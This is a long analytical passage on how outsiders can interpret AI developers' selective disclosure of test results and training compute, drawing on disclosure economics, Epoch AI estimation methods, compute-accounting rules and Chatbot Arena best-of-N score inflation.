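A developer that is known to have run the test but would publish only half its good results leaves outsiders' forecast at 46 percent, the same as if it had run the test half the time. Verrecchia makes the same comparison in a survey, observing that doubt about whether information exists works like a disclosure cost. Requiring this developer to say whether it ran the test would accomplish nothing, because outsiders already know it did.

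So when a developer cites trade secrets, an outsider should ask how often the same reason would have stopped it from publishing a good result. Trade secrecy may nearly always stop a developer from publishing a full account of a training method, but it should almost never stop it from saying whether a model passed or failed, since a pass reveals little that a rival could use. Trade secrecy is therefore a much weaker excuse for withholding a pass-or-fail result.

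Smith suggests using the cost explanation where managers clearly have the information, and Dye's where outsiders can't tell whether they do, as with drug trials that finish at unpredictable times. AI data include both kinds. Every large training run produces a record of pretraining loss, so outsiders know that OpenAI and Anthropic have one. Tests for a particular danger are optional, so outsiders can't be sure whether a developer has results from them.

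### When the developer's motive is unclear

Silence is harder to interpret for an outsider who doesn't know what the developer is trying to achieve. Suppose the same index has gains between 0 and 20, there is no cost of publishing, and there is a 75 percent chance that the developer has a score. By Dye's reasoning, a developer that wants to impress investors hides scores below 6.7, and silence should lower the forecast from 10 to 6.7. A developer that wants to avoid a trigger that fires at high scores hides those above 13.3, and silence should raise the forecast from 10 to 13.3.

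If the two motives seem equally likely, their effects cancel and the forecast returns to 10. This uncertainty about motive helps the developer, which can now hide half its scores instead of a third without the omission counting against it.

One company can also have reasons to hide both low and high scores. Smith describes a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news might provoke another party to do something that hurts the firm. In some versions, the firm discloses only middling results. A developer subject to a policy trigger faces a similar problem because a low score disappoints investors and a high one may prompt the regulator to act. A missing score could therefore be unusually low or unusually high, so a forecaster should widen the range around the estimate even if the central estimate stays the same.

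### Steering by choosing the test

A developer that published every result would still have influence if it also chose the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both begin by believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, and the judge knows the method and sees every result, so the judge never has to infer anything from missing results. The economist Hedlund explains that this differs from earlier research because the sender (here, the prosecutor) starts out knowing no more than the receiver (the judge) and commits to revealing everything.

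The same numbers work for a trigger if safety takes the place of guilt. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being safe. The chance of danger is then 70 percent, so a trigger set at 50 percent will fire unless new evidence lowers that estimate enough. Among 1,000 such models, a perfect test would clear only the 300 safe ones. The developer instead picks a laxer test that clears every safe model and 40 percent of the dangerous ones, or 280 out of 700. A reader who knows these rates puts the chance of danger after a pass at 280/580, or 48 percent. The trigger therefore stays off for 580 models, nearly twice as many as with a perfect test, even though the reader has interpreted the results correctly.

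This kind of steering has a limit, because a rational reader's beliefs must still be right on average. If the starting chance of danger is q and the threshold is t, no choice of test can hold the chance of danger at or below t in more than

(1 − q) / (1 − t)

of cases. With q at 0.70 and t at 0.50, that is 60 percent. With q at 0.90 it is only 20 percent. The limit applies to every form of true disclosure, including silence, as long as the reader understands what the developer is doing. A naive reader has no such protection.

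If outsiders' initial estimate of the chance of danger is below the threshold, as in the 0.30 example, the developer can keep the trigger off with a test that reveals little or nothing. A test can set off the trigger only if its worst result would raise that estimate to 50 percent, and a test so easy that every model passes doesn't change it. Before reacting to a pass, an outsider should find out how often a dangerous model would pass the same test.

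Whatever the reason for its wording, Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.6 had a similar weakness, because very different opinions led to the same reassuring answer. METR could see this because it had the questions, but someone who read only the risk report's summary could not have calculated how little the answers ruled out.

The prosecutor in the example must also stick with one investigation. A developer that can run several tests in private and publish its favourite has a further advantage, and readers have to allow for the discarded results. Milgrom analyses a case in which the seller has N observations and the buyer can take in only k of them. The seller reports the k best, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. If a developer compared its model with a rival's 20 times and published the five largest leads, the smallest of which was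 3 points, readers should assume a lead of at most 3 points in each of the other 15 comparisons. To do this, they need to know that the developer ran 20.

### How real readers react to silence

All these calculations assume that readers think hard about why a developer is silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this in a laboratory game. One player sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or leaves the report blank. The other player guesses the number. The first player earns more when the guess is high, and the second when it is accurate.

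If unravelling were complete, a blank report would lead to a guess of 1. Instead, the players with the secret reported high numbers and hid low ones, and many guessers guessed too high after a blank. If players hid only 1s and 2s, the right guess after a blank would be 1.5, but someone who ignored the silence would guess 3. The guessers knew that the other player always had a number, so they could not explain a blank in the way Dye describes.

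The players who withheld numbers did so deliberately. How much they hid depended closely on how they expected guessers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. A developer that understands its audience could also decide how much to withhold by predicting how that audience will react.

Readers who are slightly too trusting of a developer's silence can keep a trigger off. In the 0.30 example with p = 0.8, silence should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 30 percent to 68 percent. A reader who raises it by only half that amount ends at 49 percent, just below the threshold.

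Professional forecasters may well do better than laboratory players. Jin and colleagues found the excess trust when players did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people could learn to be more sceptical if they repeatedly saw what the blanks had hidden. But people who forecast AI rarely find out what a developer withheld, so they have few chances to learn.

### Earnings guidance

Stock analysts get plenty of feedback on their forecasts of a listed company's quarterly profit, because the company reports the actual figure within weeks of each quarter's end. Investors tend to reward companies that beat the forecast, so executives have a reason to want the forecast to be low by the time the figure comes out.

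*The Walk-Down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) examined a pattern in which analysts start out optimistic and then lower their estimates to a level that the company can beat. Suppose analysts first expect a profit of $1.10 a share, then cut their forecast to $0.98 after discouraging remarks from the company. If the company reports $1.00, it beats the final forecast by 2 cents even though it missed the original one by 10. The paper found that the walk-down was most pronounced when the company or its insiders went on to sell shares after the announcement, which is when a good surprise would be most valuable to them.

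This link with share sales makes deliberate steering more likely but doesn't prove it in any one case. Some companies simply had bad news and shared it early. Analysts may also have gone along willingly to stay on good terms with executives, and AI forecasters who depend on developers for access could feel the same pressure.

The walk-down also shows that a company can steer forecasts by releasing bad news. Smith notes that managers often volunteer bad news, although the simplest theory of voluntary disclosure predicts that they release only good news, and that an attempt to fit such models to company data could not explain how often they do so. He lists fear of lawsuits and the wish for a reputation for honesty among the reasons. An AI developer facing a trigger may gain more from publishing a discouraging result than an encouraging one, so an outsider should not treat modest claims as a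 sign of candour.

### Regulation Fair Disclosure and the limits of the comparison

Before October 2000, American executives could guide favoured analysts in private. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, ended this with Regulation Fair Disclosure. A company that deliberately gives analysts or investors important unpublished information must now give it to the public at the same time. If it discloses such information by accident, it must publish it promptly.

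The regulation equalised access to whatever a company chooses to reveal, but it created no general duty to reveal anything and left companies free to publicly encourage analysts to lower their forecasts. *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets* (Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki, 2006) found that analysts respond quickly to public guidance and are then more likely to finish with a forecast that the company can meet or beat.

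A similar rule for AI would require developers to tell the public whatever they tell favoured investors. It would not change p or s in the 0.30 example, because it would not cover results that never leave the company. It could still allow confidential reviews like METR's, since the US regulation exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information secret.

The AI case differs from earnings in other ways, most of which make it harder. A company certainly has information about its own profits, whereas a developer may not have run the test. Companies report profits under common accounting standards, but a developer can often design its own test. A quarterly report shows fairly soon how far guidance had moved the forecasts, but a hidden test result may never come out. Researchers could detect the walk-down because thousands of companies report every quarter. There are only a handful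 of leading AI developers, each releasing a few major models a year, so a similar pattern could go on for a long time before anyone had enough data to distinguish it from chance.

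## Establishing how much compute a developer has used

Developers once published enough about their models for anyone to work out the training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its model database, works through two examples. In 2017, Google researchers described the first transformer, the design behind nearly all language models today, in enough detail for a reader to count the operations used to train it, about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. In 2020, OpenAI reported that one of its image models had taken roughly 2,500 chip-days to train. But in 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, hardware or training compute. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports of the chips used and how long they ran.

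*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of what developers publish, gives them an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Training compute is among the things they are most secretive about, along with training data and what happens to models after release.

The drop of 18 points partly reflects changes to the scorecard, which added new questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. It is safer to compare only the six companies that appear in all three editions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that, within this group, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship. Anthropic rose to second, but a good overall rank does not mean that a company's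 compute figure is available. Epoch AI still had to estimate the training compute for every Claude model on its list of large training runs.

### Counting operations and counting chip time

An outsider who knows a model's size and how much text it trained on can count the operations:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces into which it splits text. During training, each token takes about six operations per parameter, about two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta published that Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

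Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count towards compute. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, someone who knows only the total will overestimate its compute 20-fold.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

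Utilisation is the percentage of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For OpenAI's 2020 image model, Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 chip-days by the 86,400 seconds in a day, a theoretical speed of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

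A modern run might use 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100. At 35 percent utilisation for 90 days, it would use about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider would rarely know the utilisation or the duration. If utilisation could be anything from 25 to 45 percent and the run could have lasted 60 to 120 days, the total lies between 1.3 and 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The outsider could therefore tell that the run passed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but not whether it passed one of 3 × 10^26.

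Those extremes occur only if both guesses are wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the combined 90 percent range is about 1.6 to 3.9 × 10^26, and the chance that the run passed 3 × 10^26 is about 24 percent. A forecaster can use that estimate, and so can a regulator whose rule allows for probabilities.

The number of chips is usually harder to establish than their utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical utilisation for large runs, and a forum reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* finds that it varied less than twofold across large runs over six years. If the developer owned 100,000 chips but used only half of them for this model, the lowest plausible total falls to 6.5 × 10^25, and the model may not have reached even the 10^26 threshold.

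Reinforcement learning makes the hardware method less reliable, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which uses the chips less efficiently than learning from text does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for this stage, and its appendix uses an even lower range. At 10 percent, 100,000 chips would perform only 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The same chips could therefore perform either more or fewer than 10^26 FLOP in that time, depending on how the developer divided it between reinforcement learning and learning from text.

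### Estimates for undisclosed models

If a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI can estimate the compute used from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it uses models whose compute is known to fit an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then uses each curve to estimate how much compute would produce the model's score on that benchmark, and takes the median of these estimates.

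To test the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimated 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1, which used 3.8 × 10^25, but its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true figure.

The method works poorly on newer models. Because training methods keep improving, the old curves make a recent model's training run look larger than it was. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because they work through a problem at length before answering, and this extra computation raises their scores. Most leading models are now reasoning models.

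Epoch AI grades its database entries by how uncertain they are, and each grade corresponds to a 90 percent range. The table applies these grades to an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the 10^26 threshold, assuming errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Grade | 90 percent range | Chance that the true figure exceeds 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (within a factor of 3) | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | 15% |
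| Likely (within a factor of 10) | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 | 31% |
| Speculative (within a factor of 31) | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 | 37% |

Epoch AI grades its information on GPT-4 as speculative. The grade reflects whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameters and data, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the grade suggests. Even so, by withholding details, a developer can more than double the chance that a model like the one in the table exceeds the threshold unnoticed. A rule based only on the central estimate would treat all three rows the same.

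Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the European Union uses in its AI law. Epoch AI could not confidently rule out that another 22 models had also reached that threshold.

Some entries depend on what developers choose to say about cost. Willison (2025) records that Anthropic contacted a commentator to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Renting a chip costs about $2 an hour, so $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours. At 35 percent utilisation, that is about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI allowed for other prices and costs and estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

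The remark was useful and probably true, but Anthropic chose to make it about a relatively small model. For the larger Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI cites no comment from the company and bases its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 on an educated guess from the likely sizes of related models. A developer always knows roughly how much compute it used, so its silence can't be excused on the grounds that it may not have a figure. If a developer regularly volunteers low figures, outsiders should suspect a high one when it says nothing.

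Estimates for 2026 models are even scarcer. A summary of Epoch AI's findings from September 2026 still lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run of July 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have completed larger runs that outsiders can't measure. The circulating guess of about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos Preview is based on the company's overall supply of compute, not on details of the run.

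Missing estimates can also affect how forecasting questions are settled. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions from the public, asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. If a developer releases a model without a compute figure, the organisers wait for Epoch AI's estimate. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting what Epoch AI can estimate, which depends on what the developer reveals.

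### GPT-5 and forecasts of steady scaling

Until 2025, each whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

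This is because OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all the training that follows, including reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, new reasoning techniques made post-training much more effective. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

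OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, and more time and training tasks than it had. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August.

The ranking of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by compute is more certain than either model's total. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but $200 million would buy about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilisation. So GPT-5, one of the most capable models in the world when it came out, could have been above or below a 10^26 FLOP threshold.

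A forecaster who had projected 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5 would have been too high by a factor of at least 8 to 16. Anyone who then learned of the smaller training run and lowered their forecast of GPT-5's abilities to match would have made a second mistake. Epoch AI found dramatic gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the main benchmarks of the period, as there had been from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although Transformer recounts that GPT-5 seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

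By then, the gap in compute between the largest runs and the best models had been growing for some time. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute of the largest runs grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold in all. Most of the best models over that period used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. A forecaster who plotted only the largest runs would have projected their compute correctly but been mistaken in applying that trend to the best models.

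Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months, and any further increase would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also noted that OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's compute therefore fell if one counts only the training run for its flagship model, but rose if one counts all R&D.

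### What to count as training compute

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research computing. Denain and Wu put its share at about 10 percent for OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and unreleased models. They put the share at 12 percent for Z.ai and 23 percent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. A developer allowed to choose which costs to count could therefore report a figure several times too low without inventing any numbers.

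*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules to prevent this. Its first principle is to count all the compute a developer uses to create a model, including compute for work that did not end up in it. In the table, an imaginary developer reports only the 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining it did itself.

| Other work on the same model | FLOP | The developer's reason for leaving it out | Casper and colleagues' answer |
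|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pretraining by a partner | 6 × 10^25 | Another company did it | Formal partners count as one developer |
| A larger "teacher" model | 1.5 × 10^26 | It is a different model | Count it |
| Synthetic data | 3 × 10^25 | It is data preparation | Count it |
| An abandoned version | 4 × 10^25 | Nobody uses it | Count it |
| Later fine-tuning | 2 × 10^25 | It produced a new model | Count it as development, but regulators must decide when closely related models are separate |

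The full total is 3.5 × 10^26, seven times the reported figure. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 would cover the model if the developer could use none of these excuses, but not if it could use all of them.

A compute count can miss the teacher model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported a direct cost of less than $6 million. That figure omitted the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that V3 had learned from. Synthetic data raises the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic discloses that other models generated part of the training data for Claude Fable 5, but a count limited to Fable 5's own training run would leave out the compute used to generate that data. Epoch AI, an independent estimator, leaves open whether a small model's total should include the compute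 that went into a larger model that generated its data.

The Frontier Model Forum, a group that represents large AI companies, recommends a narrower count that leaves out discarded branches and repeated calculations. This makes the figure easier to produce, and the discarded branches contributed no parameters to the finished model. But Casper and colleagues are right to include those branches, because a developer often trains several versions to find the best one, and the compute used on the rejected versions is part of that search.

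They would exempt open models and data that a developer gets free from others, because the developer often can't find out how much compute went into them, and everyone else has access to them too. With this exemption alone, a company could openly release its own half-trained model, download it again and restart its compute count from zero. To prevent this, they suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months.

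A second exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers or training a model to refuse criminal requests. This exemption is easier to abuse, because training that helps a model recognise dangerous requests may also help it follow ordinary ones, and the developer would decide how to label that training. Casper and colleagues want an auditable justification for each exemption, in an itemised report that also explains any estimates. If the report gives the exempt amounts, readers who doubt an exemption can add the compute back to the total.

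They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can spend money to reduce the compute it uses. Training material written by human experts is expensive but uses no FLOP, while synthetic data is cheap but takes a lot of computation. A developer that switches from synthetic data to human experts to stay under the compute threshold may then reach the cost threshold.

Compute used for shared research is the hardest to allocate. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments that help two models, one with a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the other with 6 × 10^25. If the company may assign all the experiments to the larger model, which is already above the threshold, the smaller one stays below it. Splitting them evenly brings the smaller one exactly to the threshold. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas will remain, and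 mention that a rule could apply to a developer or a family of models instead. Applying it to the developer as a whole would remove the incentive to move compute between its models.

### Checking a declared figure from outside

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and building permits, and can estimate how many chips a site holds from how much power it draws. Its formula multiplies each chip's power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.08 to cover cooling and the building's other needs. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a site that draws about 138 megawatts could hold about 100,000 of them.

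The calculation is less accurate if the outsider doesn't know which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts for 103,000 H100-equivalents. Two years later, it had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million. That is roughly 1,900 watts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1,100 in 2025, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Assuming the wrong generation of chip could make the estimate wrong by a factor of nearly two.

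A good estimate of a developer's computing capacity can rule out a large training run. Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. At 45 percent utilisation, a developer would need at least 7,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, so one that has fewer, and rents none, almost certainly hasn't crossed that threshold. This method can't rule out such a run by the leading developers, because they have far more compute. Of the five that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceXAI had the least at the end of 2025, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents.

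Satellite images can show only how much compute these companies could have used. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026 had a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 35 percent utilisation, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over two days. Images show the buildings and sometimes the power plant next door, but not what the chips are calculating. Companies can also split a training run between sites. Google and OpenAI used several clusters for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, so even a full account of one building would not have covered all of either run.

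An outsider can still check whether a figure fits the developer's overall compute budget. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025, averaging about 900,000 if growth was steady. At 35 percent utilisation, that average capacity would perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the capacity went to research and training. If final runs took between 10 and 23 percent of that half, as at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, they would have used about 0.5 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in total.

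A declared total well outside that range would need an explanation, but a figure of either 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 for any one model would be consistent with the range. The budget is also based partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and OpenAI is the only one of the five developers to have published its power capacity over time.

Other commercial records can fill some of the gaps, though each covers a different part of the calculation.

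| Record | What it helps establish | What it leaves open | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Where large sites are and when they open | Which customer uses them, and for what | Image companies and local authorities |
| Power connections | The most chips a site can run | The type of chip and how busy it is | Utilities and site owners |
| Chip sales | Total supply, and sometimes the buyer | Resale, renting and smuggling | Chip makers and customs offices |
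| Cloud records | How many chips a customer rented and for how long | The customer's other suppliers, and often the purpose | Cloud companies |
| Stock-market filings | Spending on compute | How much went on each model | The developer, under securities law |

Chip sales data are most useful for estimating the compute of the industry as a whole. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, one analysis estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Another reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. Sales data can therefore miss large quantities of hardware, but comparing both parties' records of the same trade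 can expose the omission.

Cloud companies could do something similar for training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. To bill their customers, these companies have to know how many chips each one rented and for how long. An auditor could add up the bills to get two of the four numbers in the hardware formula without asking the developer.

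Cloud companies' records may be the best available check on those two companies, but the records are private and the cloud companies aren't neutral. Some have invested in the developers they supply, and all would risk losing a customer by volunteering its data. The records also cover only rented hardware. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide largely because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips.

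Denain and Wu have found stock-market filings to be the best source on spending so far. Their figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents both companies published before listing in Hong Kong. Larger developers are starting to provide similar data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. If a tenth of that went on one training run, it would buy about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilisation. The tenth is an assumption, however, and the total also covers the cost of serving customers.

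A developer's compute figures are much easier to check if it commits to some details beforehand. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that companies state the expected dates and compute of a run, and the location, owner and capacity of the cluster. Companies could share some of this only with governments. Suppose a developer names a cluster of 100,000 H100s, says that it ran for 90 days and declares 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Those numbers imply a utilisation of 6 percent, far below the usual level for pretraining. An auditor would then know to ask for the logs, because the cluster may have stood idle or spent most of its time on reinforcement learning, or the developer may have left something out.

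Belfield also argues that training sites will become increasingly obvious, because a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for a frontier run. This now looks less certain, because SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. When several companies share a site, or one run is spread over several sites, observers can infer less about any one model from the size of a building.

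Chips could also record their own use. In the usual proposal, each chip would log how much computation it had done and sign the log cryptographically so that its owner could not alter it. An inspector could then compare the log with the developer's declaration. Ordinary chips already have performance counters, but their operators control them. The proposed version would also have to withstand tampering by someone who physically possesses the chip, and no regulator relies on one yet. Even a perfect log would show only the amount of computation, not which model it was for, so the accounting rules would still matter.

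If chip meters were ready, they could spread quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if every new chip had a meter and no older chips were retired, metered chips would make up about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold after one year, and 84 percent after two. The unmetered chips would still be more than enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so an inspector would also need to know where they were.

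### More capability from the same compute

Even a perfectly accurate compute figure would be a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it used to be. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using published methods and public data from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared how much compute the models needed to reach the same benchmark score. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

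That is slower than any of the yearly reductions Barnett gives, but it doesn't establish the rate at leading developers. Patel and Han used no more than 10^19 FLOP per model, one ten-millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. They looked only at pretraining and could test only what developers had made public. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, and that better designs mattered mostly because they made much larger runs possible, which a test at fixed compute can't measure.

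If data is nearly as important at full scale, an outsider who learns only the training compute is missing the larger source of improvement. Developers are also as secretive about training data as they are about compute, which is true of few other topics. Two companies could truthfully declare 10^26 FLOP and have models of very different ability because one had much better data.

Reinforcement learning widens the gap further. If it reduces the pretraining compute needed by roughly a factor of ten, as Epoch AI estimates, a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP could match an older one that took 10^26 while staying well under a threshold that the older model reached. The time a model spends reasoning before it answers also adds to its abilities, without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI finds that AI capabilities began to improve faster when developers increased both reinforcement learning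 and reasoning time, but it can't cleanly separate their effects because both increased over the same few months.

Casper and colleagues propose revising thresholds regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Even if the compute needed to reach a given capability fell only threefold each year, the slow end of Barnett's range, a 10^26 threshold would have to drop to about 10^25 within two years to catch equally capable models. Each reduction would bring in more models from smaller developers, many of them harmless. Regulators would also face more cases like the 22 models that Epoch AI could not confidently place below 10^25.

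## Weighing the results that developers choose to publish

As training compute becomes a weaker guide to what a model can do, forecasters rely more on test results. Many of these come from developers, and an outsider should ask five questions before using one:

1. Who chose the test? A developer can pick one that suits its model, so a result deserves more weight if someone else chose the test in advance.
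2. How many attempts did the developer make? The best of many scores is partly luck.
3. What did the developer leave out? Common omissions are the exact version of the model, the computing power it used to answer, the range of error, and the scores on other tests.
4. Can outsiders rerun it? They need the same questions and the same model, and often have neither.
5. Why did it appear now? If a result comes out alongside a product launch or a policy proposal, the developer might not have published the opposite result.

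Developers often leave some of these questions unanswered. The result can still be useful, because an outsider can sometimes estimate how much to correct it.

### Llama 4 and the best of 27 variants

In early 2025, Chatbot Arena was the most influential ranking of AI models. A visitor to the site types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of the time when the two are compared.

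*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested 10 on the main ranking between January and March, while no academic lab tested any.

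Suppose that all 27 of Meta's variants were equally good. Their scores would still differ, because each depends on a limited number of votes. If these random errors follow a bell curve, a single variant has a 2.3 percent chance of scoring more than 2 standard deviations above its true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

1 − 0.9772^27 ≈ 0.46

On average, the best of the 27 scores comes out about 2.0 standard deviations too high. A good approximation for N attempts is

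average excess ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − 0.375) / (N + 0.25))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. With N at 27, the share is 0.977 and the answer is 2.0. The last column of the table assumes that a single Arena score has a standard deviation of 11 points.

| Attempts | Average excess of the best score (standard deviations) | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
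| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts, so an outsider needs only a rough estimate of that number. An outsider who guessed 10 attempts when there were 27 would subtract 17 points instead of 22.

The figure of 11 points comes from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the site that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each plus or minus about 21 points. If those are 95 percent ranges, each score's standard deviation is about 11 points. A gap of 17 points or more would then arise by chance in over a quarter of such pairs, yet four other models ranked between the two copies.

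In practice, a developer's variants differ in quality, so the best one's lead is partly real. Two versions of a larger Aya Vision model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain. Suppose the true levels of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the random errors in their scores do too. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the best one will be about 28 points above the average. Half of that lead is luck, so the model's score would fall by about 14 points if someone tested it again.

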